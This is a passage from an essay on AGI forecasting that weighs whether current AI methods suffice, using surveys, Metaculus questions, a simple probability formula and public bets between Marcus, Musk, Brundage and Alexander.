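The simplest reply to all these candidates is that AI systems have overcome past limits, both on ARC and in mathematics. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about whether certain networks always contain a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Genewein and colleagues list further results by AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Each success is a reason to distrust the next claim that something is impossible. The successes are weaker evidence that no limits remain, because people tend to propose limits close to what machines can already do, and machines will soon pass many of those. Overcoming some of the earlier limits also took new ideas such as reasoning training, so the record does not show that scaling alone was enough. Genewein and colleagues themselves allow that the current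 approach may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

Another reply is that AI may be able to automate research without the missing ingredient, and the automated researchers could then find it. Kokotajlo holds a version of this view. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that level as helping about as much as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That would speed up experiments a great deal, but an excellent engineer can work for years without having an idea as important as the transformer, so meeting the threshold is poor evidence that AI can find a missing insight.

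The third reply is that the missing ingredient may come soon. Alexander makes this case in Astral Codex Ten, accepting for the sake of argument that language models will never be AGI. He pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree and asks how far back AGI would branch off. LeCun would keep deep learning but abandon language models, so he needs an advance about as large as the transformer. The more of the present approach someone rejects, the larger the advance they need.

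Lindy's law, his rule for estimating the wait from the age of the last comparable advance, follows from one assumption. Suppose that advance came *a* years ago, and that the gap between it and the next one will last *D* years in total. If we are equally likely to be at any point in the gap, the fraction that has passed, *a*/*D*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within *t* years if *D* is at most *a* + *t*, which means that *a*/*D* is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*). The probability of this is

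1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*).

It reaches 25% when *t* = *a*/3 and 50% when *t* = *a*. Applied to several of the advances on Alexander's list, the formula gives these waits from 2026:

| Last comparable advance | Age in years | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
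| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| RLHF and chatbots (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on the starting event. The date by which the chance reaches 25% ranges from mid-2027 to 2046, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between the rows.

The rule's accuracy also depends on when someone uses it. If the 1967 perceptron and deep learning in 2010 count as consecutive advances, then in 1968 the rule would have given a 2% chance of a wait as long as the actual one. In 1988, near the middle of the gap, it would have been almost exactly right. In 2009, it would have given deep learning a 2% chance of arriving within a year. The rule is reasonable on average over all the years in which someone could have used it, but people more often ask when the next advance will come just after a recent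 one has made AI exciting, which is when the rule tends to predict it too soon.

Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter. Later ideas may be harder to find, but there are far more researchers, and AI may soon do research too. He also expects little delay between a discovery and its full use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, and they now have the chips. A short delay is plausible for a new network design that suits those chips, but less plausible for Sutton's kind of learner, which would have to act in the world and wait for the results.

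An advance as large as the transformer might also fail to supply the missing ingredient. If one in three such advances would supply it, a 25% chance of one by 2029 means only about an 8% chance that the first one supplies the ingredient by then. Alexander's estimate is still a good answer to anyone who thinks that needing a new paradigm puts AGI safely in the distant future, but it does not establish a particular date.

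### If AI cannot invent what it lacks

The strongest version of the missing-ingredient view is that current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the ingredient they lack. On this view, more chips produce better tools and faster experiments, but automated researchers keep improving existing methods because they cannot think of different ones. If this is right, the second reply fails, because the systems would need the missing ingredient in order to find it.

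A model could much more plausibly invent some of the proposed missing ingredients than others. A model that forgets everything between jobs could still invent a better form of memory, just as a forgetful scientist with good notebooks could. A model that needs too much data could design a more efficient learner if it can test its designs. But a system that cannot form original concepts may be unable to conceive of what it lacks.

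Even then, people could find the missing ingredient. They discovered the transformer with hardly any help from AI, and they can now have machines write the code and test far more of their odd ideas. A forecaster who uses the strongest version of this view to support a late date also has to argue that human researchers will not find the ingredient soon, even with this help. That could well be true if good ideas are the bottleneck and faster experiments do little to inspire them, but the argument then depends once again on an unknown waiting time.

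The mathematical results of 2026 are relevant to the dispute but don't settle it. People had already posed the cycle double cover conjecture, so Hassabis could accept the proof and still think that AI cannot find the right question. His relativity test would be more direct, but there may be too little text from before 1900 to train a capable model, and any later text included by mistake could give the answer away. A more practical test would be whether AI systems discover, without a person suggesting the idea, a training method that changes the slope of a scaling curve as the transformer did. Such a discovery would be strong evidence against the deadlock. If AI systems run most AI experiments for several years and find only small savings, the case for the deadlock will be much stronger than it is now.

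## Stated probabilities that current methods suffice

People who argue about whether current methods lack something AGI needs seldom say how likely they think that is. Surveys and forecasting sites have asked for answers, and two of the best-known results address different questions. In a survey published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast in late 2024 was a 95% chance that the first AGI would be based on deep learning. The same person could reasonably give both answers, although they seem to conflict.

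### Three questions about AGI and deep learning

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing approaches would lead to AGI. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, such as robots, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

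Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result as being about large language models. The survey's wording covered every current approach, so the doubt was broader than the headline suggests. But the wording concerned only scaling, so someone who expected AGI from deep learning plus one good new idea could also have answered "very unlikely".

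Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, is much broader because it does not specify when AGI will arrive or how many new ideas it will take. By November 2024, 267 people had answered, giving a median probability of 95% and a mean of 85%. The difference suggests that a minority disagreed strongly. For example, if eight out of every nine forecasters said 95%, the ninth would have to say 5% to bring the mean down to 85%.

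*AGI Predictions*, a set of questions posted on the online forum LessWrong in November 2020, a few months after GPT-3, invited any reader to give probabilities for three routes to AGI: deep learning with small variations, one to three more insights on the scale of deep learning, or more than three. The post gave a later GPT model combined with reinforcement learning and more scale as an example of a small variation. One commenter considered deep learning a very big deal and was surprised that so many readers seemed to think AGI needed more insights of that size. Another worried that readers could see each other's answers before giving their own.

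The table shows how one forecaster could answer all three questions. The probabilities are illustrative, and they assume that someone eventually builds AGI.

| How the first AGI is built | Chance | Is scaling enough? (AAAI) | Are small variations enough? (LessWrong) | Is it deep learning? (Metaculus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods with more resources | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small changes to deep learning | 15% | No | Yes | Yes |
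| Deep learning plus at least one major insight | 50% | No | No | Yes |
| Without deep learning | 5% | No | No | No |
| **Total chance of "yes"** | | **30%** | **45%** | **95%** |

This forecaster agrees with most AAAI respondents and with the Metaculus median. LeCun, who wants a different form of deep learning, could give much the same answer.

### What would settle them

A company could show that scaling is enough only by building AGI with the methods of early 2025 and more resources. Companies change their methods with almost every model, so nobody is likely to run that test. If a system with a new kind of memory reaches AGI in 2030, people will disagree about whether it needed the memory.

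Metaculus can't resolve the question until AGI exists, but most of the likely outcomes should then be easy to classify. A system that combines a neural network with a separate symbolic reasoner would be harder to classify, especially if each does half of the work.

The LessWrong questions also require someone to judge the size of an insight. One commenter tried to set a scale, listing reinforcement learning and the original mathematical model of a neuron as past advances comparable to deep learning. Future ones might include a full brain simulation or a replacement for backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust each parameter. The commenter considered a good way to learn from sight, sound and text together, without labels, a smaller advance.

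The reasoning training of 2024 applied reinforcement learning to a GPT model, which is the LessWrong post's example of a small variation. Progress since 2020 therefore supports the post's first route fairly well. Crox called the same training a new paradigm, so someone who uses Crox's standard could take this progress as evidence that scaling alone was not enough.

### From a share of people to a probability

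The 76% in the AAAI result is the share of respondents who chose certain words, and those words cover a wide range of probabilities, so the result does not imply a 24% chance that scaling will work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a larger survey of AI researchers, counted "unlikely" as a probability of 10% to 40%.

If the AAAI respondents used the word in the same way, their average probability that scaling would work could be anywhere from about 10% to about 54%. The low end assumes that the 76% all meant zero and the others meant 40%. The high end assumes that the 76% all meant 40% and the others were certain that scaling would work (0.76 × 40% + 0.24 × 100%). The true average is probably well inside that range, but it can't be calculated from the published percentage alone.

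Support for symbolic techniques helps explain the doubts about scaling. AAAI asked what share of the techniques required for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, and 62% of those who answered said at least half. It is unclear how to measure that share, because a neural network that writes and runs its own planning program could count as mostly neural or mostly symbolic.

Some respondents also had doubts because of the state of the field at the time. They told Live Science that test scores had levelled off and that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Epoch's index kept rising at about the same rate into 2026, so this reason is now much weaker. Stuart Russell, who helped organise the report, gave a more lasting reason. He argued that current approaches all train large circuits that pass information in one direction, and that such circuits have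 to be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly. He thinks the resulting gaps explain why ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. A reasoning model runs its circuit many times before it answers, which may get around part of the problem, but better test scores do not show that the gaps have gone.

### How much wording matters

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, about 15% of those they contacted. All had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

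An occupation is made up of tasks, so these dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the 69-year gap. Respondents to the questions about occupations were first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made them think of obstacles. They may also have been thinking of physical work, or of the time employers take to adopt a machine, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

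A smaller change to the questions also affected the forecasts. The survey gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. On the question about tasks, the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. Many respondents seem to have had no settled forecast and to have formed one from whatever the question brought to mind.

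The phrase "scaling up current approaches" may therefore have led respondents to the AAAI survey to give lower answers. It suggests making the chatbots of 2025 larger without changing anything else, which no company planned to do. Fewer people might have doubted current methods if the survey had asked whether AGI needs another discovery as important as deep learning. The phrase "based on deep learning" makes it easier to answer yes, because it allows for almost any amount of further invention.

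Experts have also underestimated recent progress on specific tasks. In 2023, the researchers expected it to take 22 years for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Less than three years later, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a similar underestimate. The median expert on its panel predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. These underestimates are a good reason to expect high test scores earlier than experts do, but, as with ARC, they are weaker evidence about whether current methods suffice.

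### What researchers think drove progress

People who think AI improved mainly through computing power have more reason to expect scaling to keep working than people who credit new algorithms. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade if one of five inputs had been halved: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress least. But they considered all five important, and the researchers concluded that the fairly even answers are evidence against the idea that cheap computing dominates.

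The comparison is not quite fair, because the survey halved the fall in computing costs on a logarithmic scale. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, it buys about 58 times as much after ten years, but only 7.6 times as much if that growth is halved on a logarithmic scale. Respondents therefore had to imagine computing that was more than seven times as expensive by the end of the decade than it would otherwise have been, but only half as much researcher effort. Computing might have ranked first because the imagined cut was larger.

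The inputs also overlap. Funding pays for chips and researchers, and researchers produce the algorithms, so the five effects can't be added together to get total AI progress. Many respondents said that halving an input would have made no difference or would have stopped progress altogether, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

With the simple constants used earlier for the production function, halving total research input throughout the decade would have set software back by less than eight months. A respondent who thinks half the effort would have produced half the progress is in effect assuming that ideas do not get harder to find. The survey shows that many AI researchers do not share the forecasting models' assumptions, but it does not show which view is right.

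Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about a future in which AI speeds up their work. Most of them named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. Their answers suggest a larger role for computing power than the broad survey did, but they concern what would limit progress once AI had made research labour plentiful. Computing power could be the tightest constraint then even if it was not the main cause of earlier progress.

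### How the probability enters a timeline

The formula drawn earlier from Christiano's argument combines *p*, the probability that current methods suffice, with the chance of AGI by year *T* if they do, *F*(*T*), and if they don't, *G*(*T*):

P(by *T*) = *p* · *F*(*T*) + (1 − *p*) · *G*(*T*).

Suppose the chance of AGI within ten years is 70% if current methods suffice and 25% if they don't. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance that current methods suffice would then put the overall chance of AGI within ten years at 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 25% = 52%. One who thinks there is a 30% chance would put it at 38.5%. Forecasters can therefore differ by a factor of two on whether current methods suffice, yet their ten-year forecasts may differ by only 13.5 percentage points.

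The effect of *p* is proportional to the difference between *F* and *G*, so it depends on how long a new idea would take. In the table, *F* stays at 70% and *G* varies. The median waits are based on the assumption that, within each case, the chance of AGI is the same every year.

| *G*: chance within ten years if AGI needs a new idea | Overall chance within ten years, *p* = 30% | Overall chance within ten years, *p* = 60% | Median wait, *p* = 30% | Median wait, *p* = 60% |
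|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.5% | 44% | 66 years | 13 years |
| 25% | 38.5% | 52% | 15 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 56% | 62% | 8 years | 7 years |

In the top row, the disagreement about *p* moves the date by more than 50 years. If *p* is 30% and discoveries are very slow, the chance of AGI cannot reach 50% until there have been decades in which a new idea could arrive. In the bottom row, the same disagreement moves the date by about one year. Alexander expects new paradigms to come quickly, so he can accept the AAAI respondents' doubts about scaling without changing his dates much. Those doubts matter far more to someone who thinks a new idea could take generations, and the AAAI percentage gives no information about how long one would take.

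*p* and *F* also have to refer to the same methods. Using the Metaculus figure of 95% as *p* and keeping the other numbers gives a 68% chance of AGI within ten years. Reading the AAAI result as a 24% chance gives 36%. The first calculation is wrong because *F* applies to methods that already exist, while the 95% includes forms of deep learning that nobody has invented. The chance of AGI within ten years by *any* kind of deep learning has to account for the time needed to invent them.

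A reader cannot infer *p* from a forecast date alone either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Since a median date marks a 50% chance, this implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. A forecaster who believes current methods will probably suffice could reach that figure with *p* = 60%, *F* = 60% and *G* = 10%, and a sceptic could reach it with *p* = 20%, *F* = 80% and *G* = 30%.

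Forecasters can check their answers by estimating the overall chance directly and comparing it with the formula's result. A reader of *AGI Predictions* did this for four of the post's other questions, which were linked by the same rule. The reader's instinctive answer to one was about 41%, but their answers to the other three implied 47.6%. Another reader advised adjusting all four answers until they agreed, because the order of the questions gave no reason to trust the first three more.

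The formula also shows how much a forecaster should learn from waiting. With *p* = 60%, *F* = 70% and *G* = 25%, ten years without AGI would lower *p* to

0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 37.5%.

The forecaster would have good reason to doubt current methods but not to dismiss them, because they had a 30% chance of taking longer. A more confident forecaster, who had put *F* at 95%, would have to cut *p* from 60% to 9%.

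## Bets on scaling and the charge of moving goalposts

Someone who gives current methods a 30% chance of producing AGI can keep that estimate for years without any event proving it wrong. A bet is easier to settle, because both sides have to agree beforehand on what would count as losing. People on both sides of the scaling dispute have proposed bets since 2022, though some of the best-known offers were never accepted.

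### Alexander's bet on image models

In 2022, image generators could draw a cat and a top hat but often put the hat on the wrong head. Sceptics took such errors as a sign that the models lacked compositionality, the ability to understand how the parts of a sentence combine. Scott Alexander thought larger models would stop making these mistakes, and that June he bet a reader called Vitor that this would happen within three years.

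The two agreed on five prompts. One asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Another asked for a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. A model would get ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one attempt was completely right.

Alexander claimed victory after only three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not generate people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. Readers objected to this and to his generous reading of some pictures. Outside raters agreed with them, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025, shortly before the deadline, ChatGPT's new image generator drew the scenes correctly with people in them, and he claimed victory again with much stronger evidence.

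Gary Marcus was not a party to the bet, but he had helped make the problem famous by asking for a horse riding an astronaut. He answered the 2022 claim by arguing that success on a handful of prompts could not show that models understood how words combine. The bet's terms give this objection some support. A model that draws each scene correctly only one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and so about a 77% chance of winning the whole bet. Later image generators are far more reliable than the bet required.

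The bet also did not specify how the winning model had to work. OpenAI built its 2025 generator into a language model, whereas its earlier image models had gradually turned random noise into a picture. Alexander was right that the errors would disappear by the deadline, but the result is weaker support for his view that size alone would remove them.

### Marcus's challenges to Musk

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has repeatedly predicted AGI within a few years. Marcus first offered him a bet in May 2022, after Musk wrote that he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus mentioned Melanie Mitchell's suggestion that they use Long Bets, a website that hosts public wagers.

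Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, published the terms. Musk would win if AI passed three of five tests:

1. explain the characters and their motives in a film;
2. do the same for a novel;
3. cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
4. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from ordinary-language instructions;
5. convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

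Marcus offered $100,000, and other experts raised the total to $500,000. Musk did not reply.

In April 2024 Musk moved his prediction to an earlier date. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported his guess that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. Marcus's open letter *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* quotes Musk's reasoning that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold every nine months and that there were many software breakthroughs. Musk gave a growth rate for hardware, which was scarce, but didn't say how much of it such an AI would need, so the growth rate couldn't support his date. Marcus offered to bet $1 million this time, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million.

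Musk's silence is weak evidence about what he believed, because the terms strongly favoured Marcus. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus admitted that he would not have taken the bet in Musk's place. An AI smarter than any person would have to match the best human at every kind of intellectual work, so Marcus needed only one counterexample to win.

| When Musk said it | What he expected | Marcus's side of the bet |
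|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AGI by 2029 | $100,000, later $500,000 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person around the end of 2025 | $1 million, later $10 million |
| By early 2026 | AGI by the end of 2026 | None |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | $1 million |

The third date comes from *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post that compares several forecasters. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complained that Musk had quietly pushed the 2025 date back to 2027. The latest claim differs slightly because it excludes physical work, but the 2025 forecast failed and is a clear case of an optimist being too early.

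### The bet with Brundage

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI after six years, did accept a bet. In December 2024, he and Marcus set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing an accurate short biography or obituary, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require professional skill: writing the 10,000 lines of code from the 2022 list and writing legal briefs without invented cases. The last four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting proofs into a form a computer can check. The list leaves out physical tasks so that the result does not depend on robots.

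AI can fail only two of the ten tasks, so even if it completes the other seven, it must also write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. One reader thought any of these would be closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which would normally make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

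The bet is still open. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. He has a stake in the outcome, and his count is debatable for at least two of them. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster scores predictions made that January, reports that Anthropic's Fable model finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, close to a typical ten-year-old's time. But on the card game *Slay the Spire*, AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one, even with software designed for that game. The judges could reasonably decide that these results fall short of "almost any" new game.

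AI agents have also produced computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions. The bet instead requires a system to convert papers correctly, and a later clarification set the standard at 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas. A system that converts 95% of papers correctly would have a 36% chance of passing.

### When a model passes the test

People who expect AGI soon often accuse sceptics of naming some ability as the mark of real understanding, then dropping it once a model has that ability. Marcus's lists partly support the charge. Under his 2022 terms, passing three of five tests would have established AGI. The four non-physical tests reappear in the Brundage bet, where passing all of them would provide only half of the eight successes needed. Metaculus forecasters expected Marcus to win that bet but to lose on terms close to those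 of 2022, giving a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030.

Marcus can fairly answer the charge of moving goalposts by saying that the later list combines tests for AGI with tests for matching the most talented people, and that Brundage agreed to the list. Marcus also raised the standard before models had met the old one, rather than dropping a test because a model had passed it.

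The charge of moving goalposts better fits Matthew Barnett's reaction to a mathematics test. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered in 2022 to bet at even odds that no more than one event on a list would happen before 2026. The list included a score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a score above 90% on a set of competition problems called MATH, and a training run that used $1 billion of hardware. When a model then did much better on MATH than expected, Barnett mainly concluded that the problems were surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

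He had a good reason. The previous record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, and nobody had trained anything larger on the problems. But he noticed this only after the new result, and another forecaster told him that the result should still shorten his timelines. Although he had reinterpreted the test after the fact, Barnett eventually agreed that he would probably lose. He conceded in March 2023, before enough of the events had happened to settle the bet, because a win on a technicality would not have been interesting. Besiroglu conceded that December.

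A more general reply is that the tests never defined intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They say optimists are the ones who have moved the goalposts, by redefining AGI as high test scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

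Failing a test can be much more informative than passing it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is generally intelligent. Suppose also that a generally intelligent system would pass some test 99% of the time, and a narrower one would pass it half the time. A failure would lower the forecaster's estimate to about 0.5%, but a pass would raise it only to about 33%.

This reply has a drawback, however. If the forecaster had said that narrow systems would pass only 1% of the time, a pass would raise the probability to 96%. Changing that 1% to 50% after seeing the result is moving the goalposts. In 2025, for example, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cited that score among the evidence against AGI in the very near future. Scores on the test have since passed 90%. That doesn't require concluding that AGI has arrived, but it does mean giving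 up that piece of evidence. Anyone citing a new failure should also say what a pass would mean.

### How "scale" acquired new meanings

Marcus makes a similar charge against believers in scaling. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him complaining that for 25 years he has heard the solution will come next year, "with a little bit more data". A disappointing model can't refute that claim if nobody specifies how much more scale is needed.

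Marcus also thinks advocates have changed what they mean by "scaling". In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he quotes Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who wrote in May 2022: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In late 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged a debate about whether scaling laws had hit a wall and said the next thing to scale was the extra compute models use when answering. Marcus took this as an admission that larger models and more data were no longer enough. A research group at Stanford drew the same conclusion from OpenAI's plans.

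The quotation is less damaging in context, because de Freitas went on to list safety and computing efficiency alongside size. He was already describing an engineering programme rather than one enormous training run. Still, reasoning models do not confirm the 2022 claim that larger pre-trained models would be enough, because their gains came partly from a new training method. The weaker claim that computing power would remain the main source of progress is much easier to defend.

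Marcus's examples of failed scaling are also hard to interpret. He noted that xAI's Grok 3 used 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still made basic errors. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that 15 times the pre-training compute removes a little over a third of the avoidable loss, so nobody relying on it should have expected the errors to vanish. His *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* treated Meta's mediocre new model and Musk's decision to rebuild xAI as two failed experiments. They show that money is not sufficient, but neither company changed only the amount of compute, and a badly run company can waste chips that another would use well.

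The best reply to the charge of moving goalposts is that particular curves and dates can prove wrong, and some have. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size held for two years, and Musk's 2025 date has passed. Even Alexander's view that a new paradigm would continue the trend can be tested. In Astral Codex Ten, he expects only "a few months" of confusion first, so a plateau of two or three years would show he was wrong.

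Sceptics' forecasts need deadlines too. Marcus warned in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and in February 2025 he told investors to expect a major correction, "possibly soon". Epoch's index kept rising after that, but he gave no date or measure, so he can always say that deep learning will hit the wall later.

### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasting panels have mostly expected too little. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about risks to humanity, including some questions with early deadlines. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

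| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who underestimated language models would probably have made all four mistakes, so they are not independent. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and superforecasters expected machines to capture about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. They also failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, so this is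 only modest support for extrapolation.

The median expert on the institute's newer panel also seems to have underestimated recent progress. Errors like these are much weaker evidence about AGI, because participants' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament barely correlated with their long-term views on risk.

Well-known optimists have tended to err in the other direction. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions and marked only the olympiad gold medal as correct. The four marked wrong include Musk's 2025 date and claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate does not apply to optimists in general. Panels can underestimate test scores while executives overestimate how soon AI will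 replace people, because a high score does not mean a system will be put to use.

*Hurtling through 2026* is a more careful attempt by one forecaster. In January it gave five tasks about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year and five harder ones about 20%, so the expected total was five. By mid-August, AI had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the olympiad's hardest problem. It had probably managed a third, a simple visual novel, and arguably a fourth, a publishable mathematics paper. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

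The author judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. The count alone does not establish this, since about two to four successes would be expected that far into the year. The impression of speed comes mainly from mathematics. The author also noted that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI, which may apply to most of the tests in this section.

### What a fair test needs

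The disputed mathematics paper shows why a bet needs an independent judge, applying wording that both sides have accepted. AI agents had found new proofs, but some readers doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves. The forecaster had been thinking mainly of the proofs and called the prediction beaten "in spirit". The AI models that helped with the scoring disagreed with each other about some of the other tasks.

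A forecasting question needs a clear target as well as a named judge. One question in the 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, superforecasters gave this about a 21% chance by 2050. A follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy to the same degree. Superforecasters from the same tournament gave that only a 13% chance by 2070.

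The task should also be new to the system. A reader of *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* worried that models would already have seen the olympiad questions in training. Much of this objection does not apply to the olympiad, because the organisers set new problems every year, whereas the questions in MMLU and MATH were public. The bettor also said in advance that if AI failed to win gold, it would mean that superintelligence was further away and that better search methods mattered more than larger models. Few other bettors have said beforehand how they would interpret a loss.

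A budget limit matters because enough money and tailoring can turn a general question into a narrow engineering project. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of compute and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. Their bet also has a date, a panel of judges, and films and novels that the system has not seen. It is the best designed of these bets, but it doesn't specify what method the system must use. Marcus could lose because someone invents a replacement for the transformer, even though he has long called for new ideas.

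A bet on scaling itself would have to hold the method fixed. For example, one side could claim that by the end of 2028, a model trained with its developer's 2026 methods and 100 times the compute will solve half of 50 research problems that specialists write after training ends. The two sides would also agree on a cost limit for each answer and choose the referees. If the largest runs now cost about $500 million, and the compute a dollar buys grows by 50% each year, the training run would cost around $22 billion, which no company is likely to spend on methods it knows are out of date.

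A cheaper version could start with a $1 million model and stop at a $100 million one. Researchers would publish the predicted score before the last run, and a large miss would count against their curve. An accurate prediction would show that the curve holds for models costing up to $100 million, but the two sides would still have to argue about whether it holds for the next factor of 100.
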